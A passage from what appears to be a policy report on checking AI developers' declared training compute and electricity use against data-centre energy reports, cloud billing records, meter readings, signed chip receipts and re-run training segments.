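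More recent energy figures are larger but not always better supported. The 5 GWh figure for the larger Apertus model is based on an assumed power draw. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists GPU hours and rated power, which give 21.6 GWh for the 405B model. At the example run's 1.0 kW per GPU, the same hours would give 30.8 GWh, still excluding cooling.

López-Rauhut and colleagues put the electricity for the whole Moshi project at about 5.2 GWh, with a PUE of 1.25. The Moshi total is higher than the Apertus figure, although Apertus is ten times the size, because it includes the electricity used for experiments. Few projects are accounted for this completely. Hugging Face has had a field for training emissions since 2022, but Wang and colleagues found that it is filled in for less than 0.2% of repositories. They estimate that training the site's 5,227 most downloaded models emitted 60,000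 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000.

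## Comparing the log with data-centre electricity reports

The log for the example run records 13.4 GWh for the servers, or 16.1 GWh with cooling and power losses, all used at one site over 60 days. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's figure could look for a report on the whole building's electricity use. Governments have begun to collect such reports, mostly to plan power grids and encourage efficiency. The table lists five that exist or may soon exist.

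| Report | Who files it | Contents | Frequency | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Total and computing energy in kilowatt-hours, water, reused heat, renewable energy | Yearly, by 15 May | Totals and averages for each country and the EU |
| EU label | The same data centres | Grades for PUE and water use, energy sources | Yearly, from August 2027 | A label for each site |
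| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment | Energy use and site characteristics | Yearly, from 2027 | National statistics |
| Barragán–Beyer bill (not passed) | US sites above 50 MW that house AI | All environmental impacts | Yearly | Everything except confidential commercial information |
| California's SB 253 | Companies above a $1 billion threshold that do business in the state | Emissions from the company and the energy it buys | Yearly | Company totals |

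### The EU's database and A-to-G label

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) has required European data-centre operators to report since 2024. The example run's servers have a combined power rating of 12.75 MW, about 25 times the reporting threshold, so any European site that hosted the run would have to report.

Operators measure total energy where it enters the site, and computing energy at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that keeps servers running during a power cut. They must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years, which would let an auditor trace an old figure to the meter that produced it. The Commission can see every site's figures, and national governments can see those for their own territory, but both must keep them confidential.

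Only around a third of operators had submitted all the required data when Digital Watch published *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*, which describes the Commission's plans for a rating scheme.

The European Commission adopted that scheme, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September 2026. Giordano and Pollet (2026), in *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism*, attribute an earlier delay to a dispute over nuclear power. The regulation could not enter into force until the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period should have ended in late November, but it is unclear whether either institution objected or asked for more time.

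Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, under which the database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027. Grade A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and G means more than 1.9. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a March draft with the same scale, sets grade B at 1.15 to 1.25. The example run's site, with a PUE of 1.2, would receive a B. An outsider who knew that the servers had used 13.4 GWh could then calculate a total of between 15.4 and 16.7 GWh. That would help a developer that rents its accelerators and does not know the building's PUE, although the grade covers a whole year and the run lasted only two months.

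The label would not give any figure in kilowatt-hours. In the March draft it gives a size category, but the largest starts at 10 MW, so sites of 12 MW and 500 MW would be in the same category. The law firm Philip Lee notes that the site's other figures remain confidential.

Two changes in the July draft would affect comparisons with a log. First, operators would measure computing energy at the racks. This should make PUE values slightly worse, because electricity lost on the way to the racks would no longer count as computing energy, although Linklaters expects the values to improve. With a 2% loss, a PUE of 1.14 would become 1.16 and the site's rating would drop from A to B. Second, operators could subtract the electricity they use to raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse, so the reported total may be lower than the amount of electricity on the bill.

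None of this requires an independent check. The March draft has a field for operators to name a certification scheme under which a third party has validated their monitoring and reporting. Linklaters says a review due by the end of 2028 may consider partial certification or auditing. Accuracy may matter more by then, since the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

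### Objections to the rating scheme

The technology industry's main complaint is that the scheme applies one scale to every climate. *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) sets out the position of CCIA Europe, a trade association. A data centre in southern Spain needs more cooling than one in Finland. A document accompanying the label explains the effect of local weather, but this explanation doesn't change the grade.

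CCIA Europe also argues that operators can improve their water grade by giving up evaporative cooling, which may increase their electricity use and emissions. It objects that the scheme's new measure of low-emission energy covers renewables and nuclear power but leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and battery discharge. The geothermal objection is puzzling because EU law normally counts geothermal energy as renewable.

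The climate objection is reasonable if investors use the grades to compare operators. It matters much less for auditing a training run, because an auditor needs the site's actual PUE whether or not the grade is fair to the operator.

Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the label for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment, an omission that bears more directly on training. A site could earn an A while thousands of accelerators sat idle, because PUE counts their electricity as computing.

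### Federal reports in the United States

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed its data-centre energy survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 data centres to file and the form to take just under nine hours each. The notice lists no questions and does not specify whether answering would be compulsory. The comment period closes on 26 January 2027.

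EIA's earlier pilots suggest what it may ask. It identified 196 companies for voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed annual electricity consumption, PUE, server metrics and on-site generation among the topics, and said it planned to make a later survey mandatory.

Even a mandatory survey would be of little use to an auditor, because a confidentiality law restricts such data to statistical purposes. The agency would publish only aggregates, and a regulator investigating one developer could not simply ask for that developer's survey response.

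Electricity companies may be another source of data. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The act requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of electricity companies. The article also describes a federally approved proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. This data would be useful to an auditor if it identified individual sites, because developers do not control utilities' meters.

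The Barragán–Beyer bill would make much more information public. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes the bill, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June. Operators would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could fine those whose reports were more than six months late, though the bill doesn't specify an amount. Reporting would have been voluntary under a 2024 version. The current bill is still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

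The bill's 50 MW threshold would exempt some large training runs. With a PUE of 1.2, the example run's 10,000 accelerators need about 15 MW even at their servers' full power rating, and a site could hold about 32,000 of them before it passed 50 MW. The bill counts connected facilities together, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting one campus into several smaller sites.

### California's company filings

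Filings under SB 253, California's corporate emissions law, cover whole companies, so an auditor would learn nothing from them about a particular building. About 2,500 companies, including the big AI developers, had to file for the first time in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before.

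Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court upheld these filings but ruled that the broader ones due in 2027, which cover emissions along a company's supply chain, are illegal. California could still appeal to the Supreme Court. A developer that trains on rented accelerators in someone else's data centre usually doesn't buy the electricity itself, so the emissions belong in its supply-chain report. Without that report, they would appear only in the data-centre company's total, along with those of every other customer.

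A company's electricity use is also hard to infer from its emissions. At the emission factors used earlier, emissions of 11,200 tonnes could come from using 16 GWh in Poland or 560 GWh in Sweden.

### Why a yearly total cannot confirm one run

Suppose the example run took place at a 50 MW site running at 80% load. The site would use about 350 GWh a year, and the run's 16.1 GWh would be 4.6% of that. Spread over the year, the run would add 1.8 MW to the site's average demand. Other customers' demand could easily change by that much from one year to the next, so an auditor could not tell from the site's annual total whether the run had used 16 GWh, 8 GWh or nothing.

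The total doesn't separate AI from other work either. The EU database includes the servers' rated performance and the amount of storage, but not the number of accelerators or a breakdown by type of work. Even if a building only trained models, its total for the year could cover six runs of this length.

A yearly report can still disprove some logs. If the site had used only 12 GWh all year, a log of 16.1 GWh would be wrong. But this check only catches developers that overstate their electricity use, and regulators have more reason to worry about understatement. Comparing the report with the total of all the site's logs would be more informative, because any large amount of electricity missing from the logs would need an explanation and might be a sign of undeclared training.

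The reports also arrive late and leave out data centres outside the EU. The example run ended on 30 April 2026, but a European operator would not have to report that year's electricity use until 15 May 2027. If the developer had trained the model in Texas and then sold it in Europe, the AI Act would still require an energy figure, but the EU database would contain nothing to compare it with.

### Hourly meter readings

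The same run is much easier to see in hourly readings. It averaged 11.2 MW over its 60 days, or 28% of the site's 40 MW load. An auditor could look for a rise in demand at the run's logged start and a fall at its logged end.

The restarts offer a stronger test. With cooling included, the accelerators drew 12 MW while active and 3.6 MW while idle, so an hour containing a 30-minute restart would show about 4.2 MWh less than an uninterrupted hour. If other customers' use typically varied by 2 MWh from hour to hour, that variation could hide a single dip. But the log has 288 restarts, and averaging over all of them would reduce the random variation to about 0.12 MWh (2 divided by the square root of 288). Invented restart times would therefore be unlikely to match the meter readings.

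The test would be weaker if the site used batteries to smooth its demand. On-site generators would reduce what the electricity company's meter records, so the auditor would need readings from every source of power. The readings would show when the accelerators were working, but not which model they were training.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), American senators urged the EIA to collect data on hourly, annual and peak consumption. The EIA's reply mentioned annual consumption but not hourly. In Europe, the Commission's March draft would have required operators to match some renewable energy purchases to their consumption in 15-minute periods. The July draft dropped this requirement from the basic measure but kept time-matching for a stricter one. Operators that want credit for the stricter measure will need detailed readings anyway, and could give them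 to an auditor without publishing them.

### Two ways to divide a building's electricity

When several customers share a site, someone has to decide how much of its electricity use to attribute to each. *Why carbon attribution is the next data centre sustainability challenge*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists unsettled questions, including how to allocate AI's emissions and whether companies' claims can withstand an audit.

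Suppose the example run shares a smaller site with a chatbot service, which uses another 10,000 of the same accelerators, and with a video company's servers. Over the 60 days, the building uses 28.8 GWh, including 24 GWh for computing equipment. The operator could divide the total among customers in proportion to either the electricity their servers drew or the servers' rated power.

| User | Rated power | Metered at the servers | Share by metered electricity | Share by rated power |
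|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 12.75 MW | 13.4 GWh | 16.1 GWh | 12.2 GWh |
| Chatbot service | 12.75 MW | 7.2 GWh | 8.6 GWh | 12.2 GWh |
| Video company | 4.5 MW | 3.4 GWh | 4.1 GWh | 4.3 GWh |
| Total | 30 MW | 24.0 GWh | 28.8 GWh | 28.8 GWh |

Dividing by rated power makes the training run's electricity use look 24% smaller. The run and the chatbot service receive equal shares, although the run used nearly twice as much electricity because the service's accelerators often waited for requests. However, the method needs only a list of equipment, which an auditor can check by walking through the building. EU law already uses a similar method for floor area. If an office building's cooling plant also serves a data centre, the operator counts a share of the plant's floor area based on the computer room's rated power.

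Metered electricity is better for checking a log, because the log is supposed to record what the run actually used. Rack meters would supply the figures where customers don't share racks.

Regulators would need to choose one method and apply it to everyone. If each user could choose, the developer would pick rated power and the other two would pick metered electricity. Their reports would add up to 25.0 GWh, and 13% of the building's electricity would not appear in any of them.

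The customer's share may then have to be divided among models. If the developer also runs the chatbot service, the operator's meters would show a single total of 24.7 GWh for both, and the developer could report some of the training electricity as the chatbot's without changing that total. Dividing the total by time, which ETSI's guidelines allow, would assign 12.4 GWh to each because both used the same number of accelerator-hours. To get closer to the real figures, an auditor would have to match the rack meters with the scheduler's record of which job used which rack.

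### Shared identifiers

An auditor can match the log with electricity records only if they use the same names for the same things. A site might appear as "data hall 2" in the log, under a brand name in the operator's report to the EU, and under a meter number in the electricity company's records. Operators file a separate report for each data centre on a campus, so several reports can have the same address.

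EU law currently identifies a site's location by its municipality. The March draft would replace this with a statistical region, which typically has between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. A region is precise enough for statistics on water shortages or climate, but using it would make the right building harder to find. Operators that rent out space may also collect figures from their customers anonymously. This protects the customers, but an auditor cannot then tell which customer a reading belongs to.

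A permanent ID number for each site would solve much of this. Operators would use it in their reports, electricity companies would link it to their meters, and developers would enter it in their logs next to the run's ID number. Cloud companies could print both numbers on their invoices. Neither number would have to be public, as long as an auditor could trace a run from the log to the racks, then to the building's meter, and finally to the figure in the government's database.

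### The case for itemised disclosure

Eric Masanet, who studies data centres' energy use at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that there is "no line item for AI" in most, if not all, of the technology industry's sustainability reports. Researchers have to estimate AI's footprint from company totals that also include services such as video streaming. Masanet adds that the industry would like credit for emissions that AI might save elsewhere, but nobody can judge whether those savings outweigh the emissions AI causes without data on both.

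Itemised reports would also make errors easier to find. For the site in the table, the operator would report 16.1 GWh for training, 8.6 for the chatbot and 4.1 for video. An auditor could compare the training figure with the log. If the operator understated one item, it would have to overstate another, or the total would no longer match the building's meter reading.

Developers may object that such figures would show competitors when they were training and on what scale. They could avoid most of this disclosure by giving the figures for each run to an auditor and publishing only yearly totals for training and for use. A developer that trained only one model in a year would still reveal roughly how much electricity the training took, but the AI Act already requires it to document that figure for the authorities.

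In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative and called on the major developers to measure and report their data centres' environmental impacts, including energy, water and land use, as PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026) reports. He also asked them to run those data centres entirely on renewable energy by 2030. The initiative is voluntary, so companies can choose not to publish their figures.

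## Checking a declared run against outside evidence

An auditor cannot confirm a single run from a yearly electricity total, but can test the developer's figures in other ways. The easiest is to compare numbers the developer already has to report, and the most demanding is to repeat part of the training. The more demanding checks also require the developer to reveal more confidential information.

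### Comparing independent estimates

For this check, the auditor needs the developer's two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture, and a reading of the electricity used. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make a third estimate by converting the electricity into accelerator-hours. In the example run, the servers used 13.4 GWh, which is 13.4 million accelerator-hours at 1.0 kW per accelerator. At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.93 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3% above the correct total.

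Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They allow a wide gap because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. But a developer that reported 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP from one method could then report almost as little as 1.87 × 10^24 from the other. The geometric mean, which they recommend for combining the two, would be about 5.9 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even a 3.5-fold gap would bring the mean below the threshold.

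The table shows the three estimates for the example run, first with correct figures and then with three false reports. The electricity reading is assumed to come from the data-centre operator and to be always correct.

| What the developer reports | From hardware | From architecture | From electricity | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 1.87 × 10^25 | 1.86 × 10^25 | 1.93 × 10^25 | 1.04 times |
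| Half the hours | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.86 × 10^25 | 1.93 × 10^25 | 2.1 times |
| Half the hours and half the training tokens | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.93 × 10^25 | 2.1 times |
| Half the utilisation and half the training tokens | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 times |

None of the false reports comes near a tenfold gap. An auditor could still catch a developer that reported half its allocated hours, because 13.4 GWh spread over 7.2 million hours would be about 1.9 kW per accelerator, more than the 1.275 kW per accelerator the servers are rated to draw.

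Halving the declared utilisation is harder to detect. The hours and electricity are correct, the three estimates agree, and a utilisation of 20% is low but believable. The auditor would need the training software's record of how many tokens it processed per second, or could ask the developer to run the same program for an hour under observation. The power readings might also help, since accelerators working at half the speed usually draw less power.

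Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because a developer can invent consistent figures. They also describe an estimate that does not use the developer's figures. Researchers can roughly predict a model's test results from the computation used in pretraining, so a regulator could estimate the computation from the results. This would be useful for spot checks on models that developers report as far below the threshold. But a small model trained on a larger one's outputs can also score well, so a high score would justify questioning the developer but would not prove false reporting.

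The European Commission can already make all these comparisons, since it has the power to request the underlying data. It could reasonably ask for an explanation whenever the declared figure and the outside estimate differ by more than a factor of two. Some honest developers would also have to explain a gap, but a good log would make that easy.

### Cloud companies' records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments check what AI developers report against the records of cloud companies that rent out accelerators. They examined these companies' privacy policies and interviewed staff at six of them to find out what data the companies already collect. The table applies their findings to the example run.

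| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could the customer distort it? | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Yes | Hardly, if at all | 14.4 million accelerator-hours |
| Power and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed | 13.4 GWh, with 10,000 accelerators exchanging data |
| Activity inside each server | Some do | By changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed | Readings for estimating utilisation |
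| The customer's code and data | No | Not applicable | Nothing |

An auditor can multiply the billed hours by the accelerators' peak speed to find the most computation the customer could have done. For the example run, this maximum is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 40% utilisation lowers the figure to 2.07 × 10^25, and using measured activity would bring it closer to the correct 1.87 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues describe even the measured figure as an upper bound for any one job, because the customer may have used some of the hours for other work.

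If the invoices showed 20 million accelerator-hours and the log only 14.4 million, the developer would have to account for the other 5.6 million. It might have used them for experiments or to serve users, or it might have left a stage of training out of the log. If the invoices showed fewer hours than the log, the developer must have used other hardware or made a mistake.

Software can help identify what the unexplained hours were for. Heim and colleagues cite a program that learned from more than 3,000 jobs and then identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job was using. But researchers mostly ran such jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. Even 95% accuracy may be too low if a cloud company has to report suspicious customers to a regulator, because the program would misclassify one in 20 jobs.

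Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn the idea into a regular audit. The cloud company would:

1. collect its allocation logs, billing records and any readings of activity or power for each customer;
2. calculate each job's operations with the hardware formula, using a default utilisation if it has no measurement;
3. add up the customer's jobs and compare their hours with the total it billed;
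4. send the totals, with supporting records, to the US government or an approved auditor twice a year.

They designed these audits for American export controls, in case the government limits how much computation foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. An auditor of training runs would need more detail than a half-yearly total. If the example run had started on 1 June, it would be split between two reports, with about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in each, and neither figure would exceed the EU's threshold. A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald want the companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies report the speed of the hardware each customer rents as well as the total operations, since a very large cluster deserves attention even if used only briefly.

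Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as "medium", meaning they would provide useful assurance but a sophisticated customer could get around them. This rating is their own judgement, not the result of a trial. They list the audits as "novel" because nobody uses them yet, but they think the US government could introduce them within about a year. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, and a bill to change that was still before Congress.

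In Europe, the main obstacle is jurisdiction. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to compel cloud companies to cooperate. In the meantime, they suggest developers could ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them voluntarily. A developer that had declared its run accurately could do this now at little cost.

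Cloud records are convincing because the cloud company wants payment for every hour, while the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it did not use. If the developer owns the data centre, nobody needs an invoice, and the same company controls both the scheduler and the training software. Erben and colleagues therefore consider cloud records less valuable when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same company.

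This is a serious limitation, because the companies that train the largest models often own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, so that it could not avoid them by claiming not to be a customer. That would ensure that the records exist, but they would not be independent, so an auditor would have to rely more on outsiders' documents, such as the electricity company's meter readings, the chip seller's invoices and repair contractors' records.

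### Making the log hard to alter

A developer that controls its own log could change it when an audit approaches. It can make such changes detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. A program could protect the example run's log as follows:

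1. It writes an entry, such as "run 17, 10,000 accelerators, 10 March, 00:00 to 06:00".
2. It combines the entry with the previous entry's hash and calculates a new hash from both.
3. It signs the new hash with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the hash and that nobody has changed it since.
4. Once a day, it sends the latest hash to the auditor.

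At the end of the run, the auditor recalculates all the hashes. If the developer had altered an entry from 10 March, every later hash would be different, and the chain would no longer match the one the auditor received on 11 March. The developer must send the hashes daily because it holds the private key and could otherwise rewrite and re-sign the whole log. The hashes reveal nothing about the entries, so the developer can send them without disclosing its plans.

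A mismatch proves that someone changed the log, but the change might have been an honest correction. This is another reason to make corrections in new entries. The method also cannot show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. A developer that used 10,000 accelerators but logged 9,000 from the first day would still have a valid chain.

The techniques are standard, but software that applies them to AI training is still experimental. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a training job and produces a signed record with hashes of the files involved. Anyone who has the files can then check that they match the record. The prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

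In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) apply the idea to language models. Each time the model's parameters change, their program makes an entry containing short fingerprints of the data used and of the parameters before and after the change. The "after" fingerprint in each entry must match the "before" fingerprint in the next, so the developer cannot replace the model between entries unnoticed. An auditor could count the changes and the data behind each one, then calculate the number of operations with the architecture formula. The program does not record accelerator-hours or electricity, so the developer would still need an ordinary log for those.

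Some of the program runs on the developer's own machines. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma protect the code that signs entries by disguising it, and they assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the program's intended use, but it is much less reasonable for a company trying to avoid regulation or a government trying to evade a treaty.

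### Records signed by the chips

The accelerators could also sign their own readings. Without a signature, an auditor cannot tell whether the operator has altered the figures or copied them from an earlier run.

The proposed public archive of chip readings would start with the unsigned figures that chips already produce. Publicly funded clusters, such as the Swiss one that trained Apertus and has more than 10,000 accelerators, would be the first to publish readings, labelled with the work the chips were doing. Researchers could use these to develop programs that distinguish training from other work, and to test how easily an operator could fool those programs. The archive would not make any reading trustworthy, and the operators who volunteered would probably be the ones regulators worry about least. But it would need no new hardware, and it would give auditors something to compare a developer's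 readings with.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed readings would work. Each chip would contain a meter that counts its activity and a private key that never leaves the chip. The auditor would receive the matching public key before training starts. In the example run, each chip would sign a statement that it was active for 1,296 hours. The auditor would check the 10,000 signatures and add up the hours to get 12.96 million. If 50 statements were missing, the developer would have to produce those chips or explain what happened to them.

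These statements would show how long the chips worked, but not which model they worked on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve this with "receipts". Each accelerator would share a sealed, tamper-proof case with a small second processor. Whenever the accelerator passed a result to another accelerator, the second processor would attach a signed receipt for the operations used to produce that result. The next chip would add its own operations and pass on the new total. By the end of the example run, each of the 10,000 accelerators would have contributed about 1.87 × 10^21 FLOP, and the finished model would carry a receipt for 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP.

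The receipts would make it much harder to leave out a stage of training. If the developer declared only the reinforcement learning, the model it started from would still come with a receipt for the pretraining. The processors could also give the auditor a less detailed statement, such as "less than 10^25 FLOP", instead of the exact total.

Counting the operations correctly is difficult because the accelerators constantly combine their results during training, so a simple sum would count the same operations many times. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that the computation used to produce training data could go unnoticed. If another model generated the data on ordinary chips, that work would have no receipt, although the Commission counts it when the data is private.

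Parts of the technology exist. Nvidia's H100 can run programs in a protected area and prove its identity by signing messages with a built-in key. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing software that uses these signed messages to estimate where a chip is, starting with its newer Blackwell chips. But a chip's location does not show how much work the chip did. Signed activity records and receipts are still proposals, and O'Gara and colleagues list using protected areas across thousands of chips as an open research question.

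Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed case in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are more cautious, expecting that early versions may have to compromise on security. Signatures are only as trustworthy as the meter and key used to produce them, and a chip's owner has unlimited time to tamper with it, so an auditor would still need to examine some chips in person.

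### Re-running part of the training

Re-running parts of the training can show whether it happened as the developer described. The idea of using re-runs to enforce rules on AI goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which built on an earlier method for proving that someone had trained a model. The auditor receives a "training transcript" with the data in the order the developer used it, the settings and a series of saved snapshots of the model. The auditor loads one snapshot, repeats the training steps that followed it and compares the result with the next snapshot.

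The method works because repeating the same steps produces almost the same parameters. Shavit considers it plausible, but does not prove, that nobody could find a false transcript that produces the same model.

The auditor re-runs randomly chosen segments, because repeating the entire run would double the computing used. The developer of the example run saved 240 versions of the model, one every six hours. Re-running one six-hour segment takes 60,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.4% of the allocated total. If 10% of the segments were false, checking ten would give the auditor a 66% chance of finding at least one false segment. Checking 27 would raise the chance to 95% and use 11% of the allocated total.

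Random checks are much less reliable if only one segment is false, and one false segment may be enough to hide a large omission. A transcript could describe the beginning and end of the example run correctly and replace the middle half with a single false segment. Ten random checks of the 121 segments would find it only 8% of the time. The auditor should therefore also measure how far the parameters moved in each segment, which takes little computation because it needs no re-running, and re-run any segment in which they moved unusually far.

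Shavit would also have software built into the chips take snapshots at random times that the developer does not choose. The software would pause the chip, copy the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of the copy. The developer would then have to show where each snapshot fits in the transcript.

At Shavit's suggested rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, each chip in the example run would hold about six. If the developer left 30 days out of the transcript, a single chip would have a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from that period, so an inspector could expose the omission by examining a handful of the 10,000 chips.

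No chip on sale in 2023 could do this, and in November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that the technology was one to five years away. Shavit describes several obstacles. The software has to find the model in the chip's memory, where each developer may store it differently. It also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Pausing one chip can hold up all the others in the run. Many older chips also lack the security features needed to prove that the software is running.

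### What re-running costs

Ordinary snapshots need no special chips, but they take up a lot of space. To restart training from one, the auditor needs the parameters and the running averages that the training software keeps for each parameter. At about 14 bytes per parameter, a snapshot of a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes, and 240 such snapshots take up about 670 terabytes.

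*SciCheck* (November 2026) describes a way to keep only a few snapshots. After each pass through the training data, the developer combines the hashes of its snapshots into a single hash and records it publicly. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the developer keeps the snapshots for those segments and deletes the rest. By the time the developer learns which segments will be checked, it can no longer change their snapshots. A large language model may go through most of its data only once, so its developer would need to do this more often, perhaps daily.

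*OVIG* (2026) explains that the length of the segments also affects how much computing an audit takes. If the example run's developer saved a snapshot every 36 minutes, it would have ten times as many snapshots, but each check would take a tenth of the computing. An auditor looking for widespread cheating needs about the same number of checks either way, so short segments save a lot of computing. They don't help an auditor find a single false segment by random checks, because the chance of finding it depends on the share of the run that the auditor repeats.

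Short segments also make the comparison more reliable, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently and the effects can grow as training continues. The auditor has to allow for these effects without accepting a false segment. In *SciCheck*, the auditor divides the difference between the two results by the distance the parameters moved during the segment, so a difference that would be trivial after a large change could be suspicious after a small one.

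Liu and Sharma have the most detailed results on language models. Their program re-runs randomly chosen steps during training. By checking 1% of the steps, it detected undeclared data almost every time, as long as there was enough of it to corrupt the model. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would extend the example run from 60 days to 71 and add about 2.7 million accelerator-hours.

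It is uncertain whether the overhead would stay that low in a larger run. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as the model in the example run, and the main speed tests used only two accelerators. A much larger cluster might have to spend more time collecting fingerprints, or the program might be able to collect them while the chips wait for one another.

Other methods avoid re-running but have more serious drawbacks. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the model or data, that it followed the declared steps. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second for each training step of a model with 10 million parameters, but the example run's model is 20,000 times larger. They also compared their program with a statistical test that looks for traces of the training data in the finished model. The test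 is fast, but it could not reliably detect when a developer had added undeclared data.

Re-running training can confirm the steps that produced a model, and therefore the number of operations. It cannot confirm the accelerator-hours or electricity used, because an efficient cluster and a wasteful one can produce the same snapshots. It also does not cover abandoned experiments or any training before the first snapshot. An auditor needs the cloud company's records and the meter readings to check these.

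The auditor also needs another 10,000 accelerators to re-run a segment of the example run in six hours, and few auditors have access to that many. An auditor working for a regulator could supervise the re-run on the developer's own cluster, which would keep the model and data on the premises but leave the developer in control of the hardware. Two governments checking a treaty would probably not accept this. Scher and Thiergart say the governments would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model or data, which they call "a tall order". They expect physical inspections can often make up for missing technology if governments are willing to allow them.

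## Looking for training runs missing from the log

All the checks so far start from a run that the developer has declared, so they cannot show whether any relevant runs are missing from the log. An auditor could confirm every entry for run 17, from the invoices to the meter readings, and still not know whether there was a run 18. Erben and colleagues therefore treat under-reporting a model's computation and failing to declare the model as separate kinds of non-compliance.

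Completeness matters more for some uses of a log than for others. An energy account that omits one in twenty equal-sized runs is about 5% too low, an error most readers could accept. Under the AI Act, a developer that hides a run must still put the model on the European market to profit from it there, and officials can then see that the model exists. Officials enforcing a treaty that caps training at 10^25 FLOP can't count on a release to reveal a hidden run. One undeclared run above the cap breaks the treaty, even if the developer never releases the model and logs all its other runs perfectly.

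### A yearly balance for one site

An inspector can also calculate how many hours the accelerators could have worked, subtract the hours with a verified explanation, and check whether enough remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", and nuclear inspectors draw up similar balances for uranium and plutonium.

Suppose the example run's 10,000 accelerators are the only ones at their site. The balance for the year could look like this:

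| Item | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 accelerators for 8,760 hours) | 87.6 million |
| Example run | 14.4 million |
| Abandoned first attempt | 2.4 million |
| Other verified work, mostly answering users' requests | 55.6 million |
| Idle between jobs or under repair | 10.0 million |
| Unexplained | 5.2 million |

The inspector can account for 82.4 million hours. The other 5.2 million are only 6% of the capacity, but they would be enough to run the whole cluster for almost 22 days. How much training that allows depends on the utilisation and the number format, which the inspector doesn't know.

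| Assumed utilisation | FLOP at 16 bits | FLOP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

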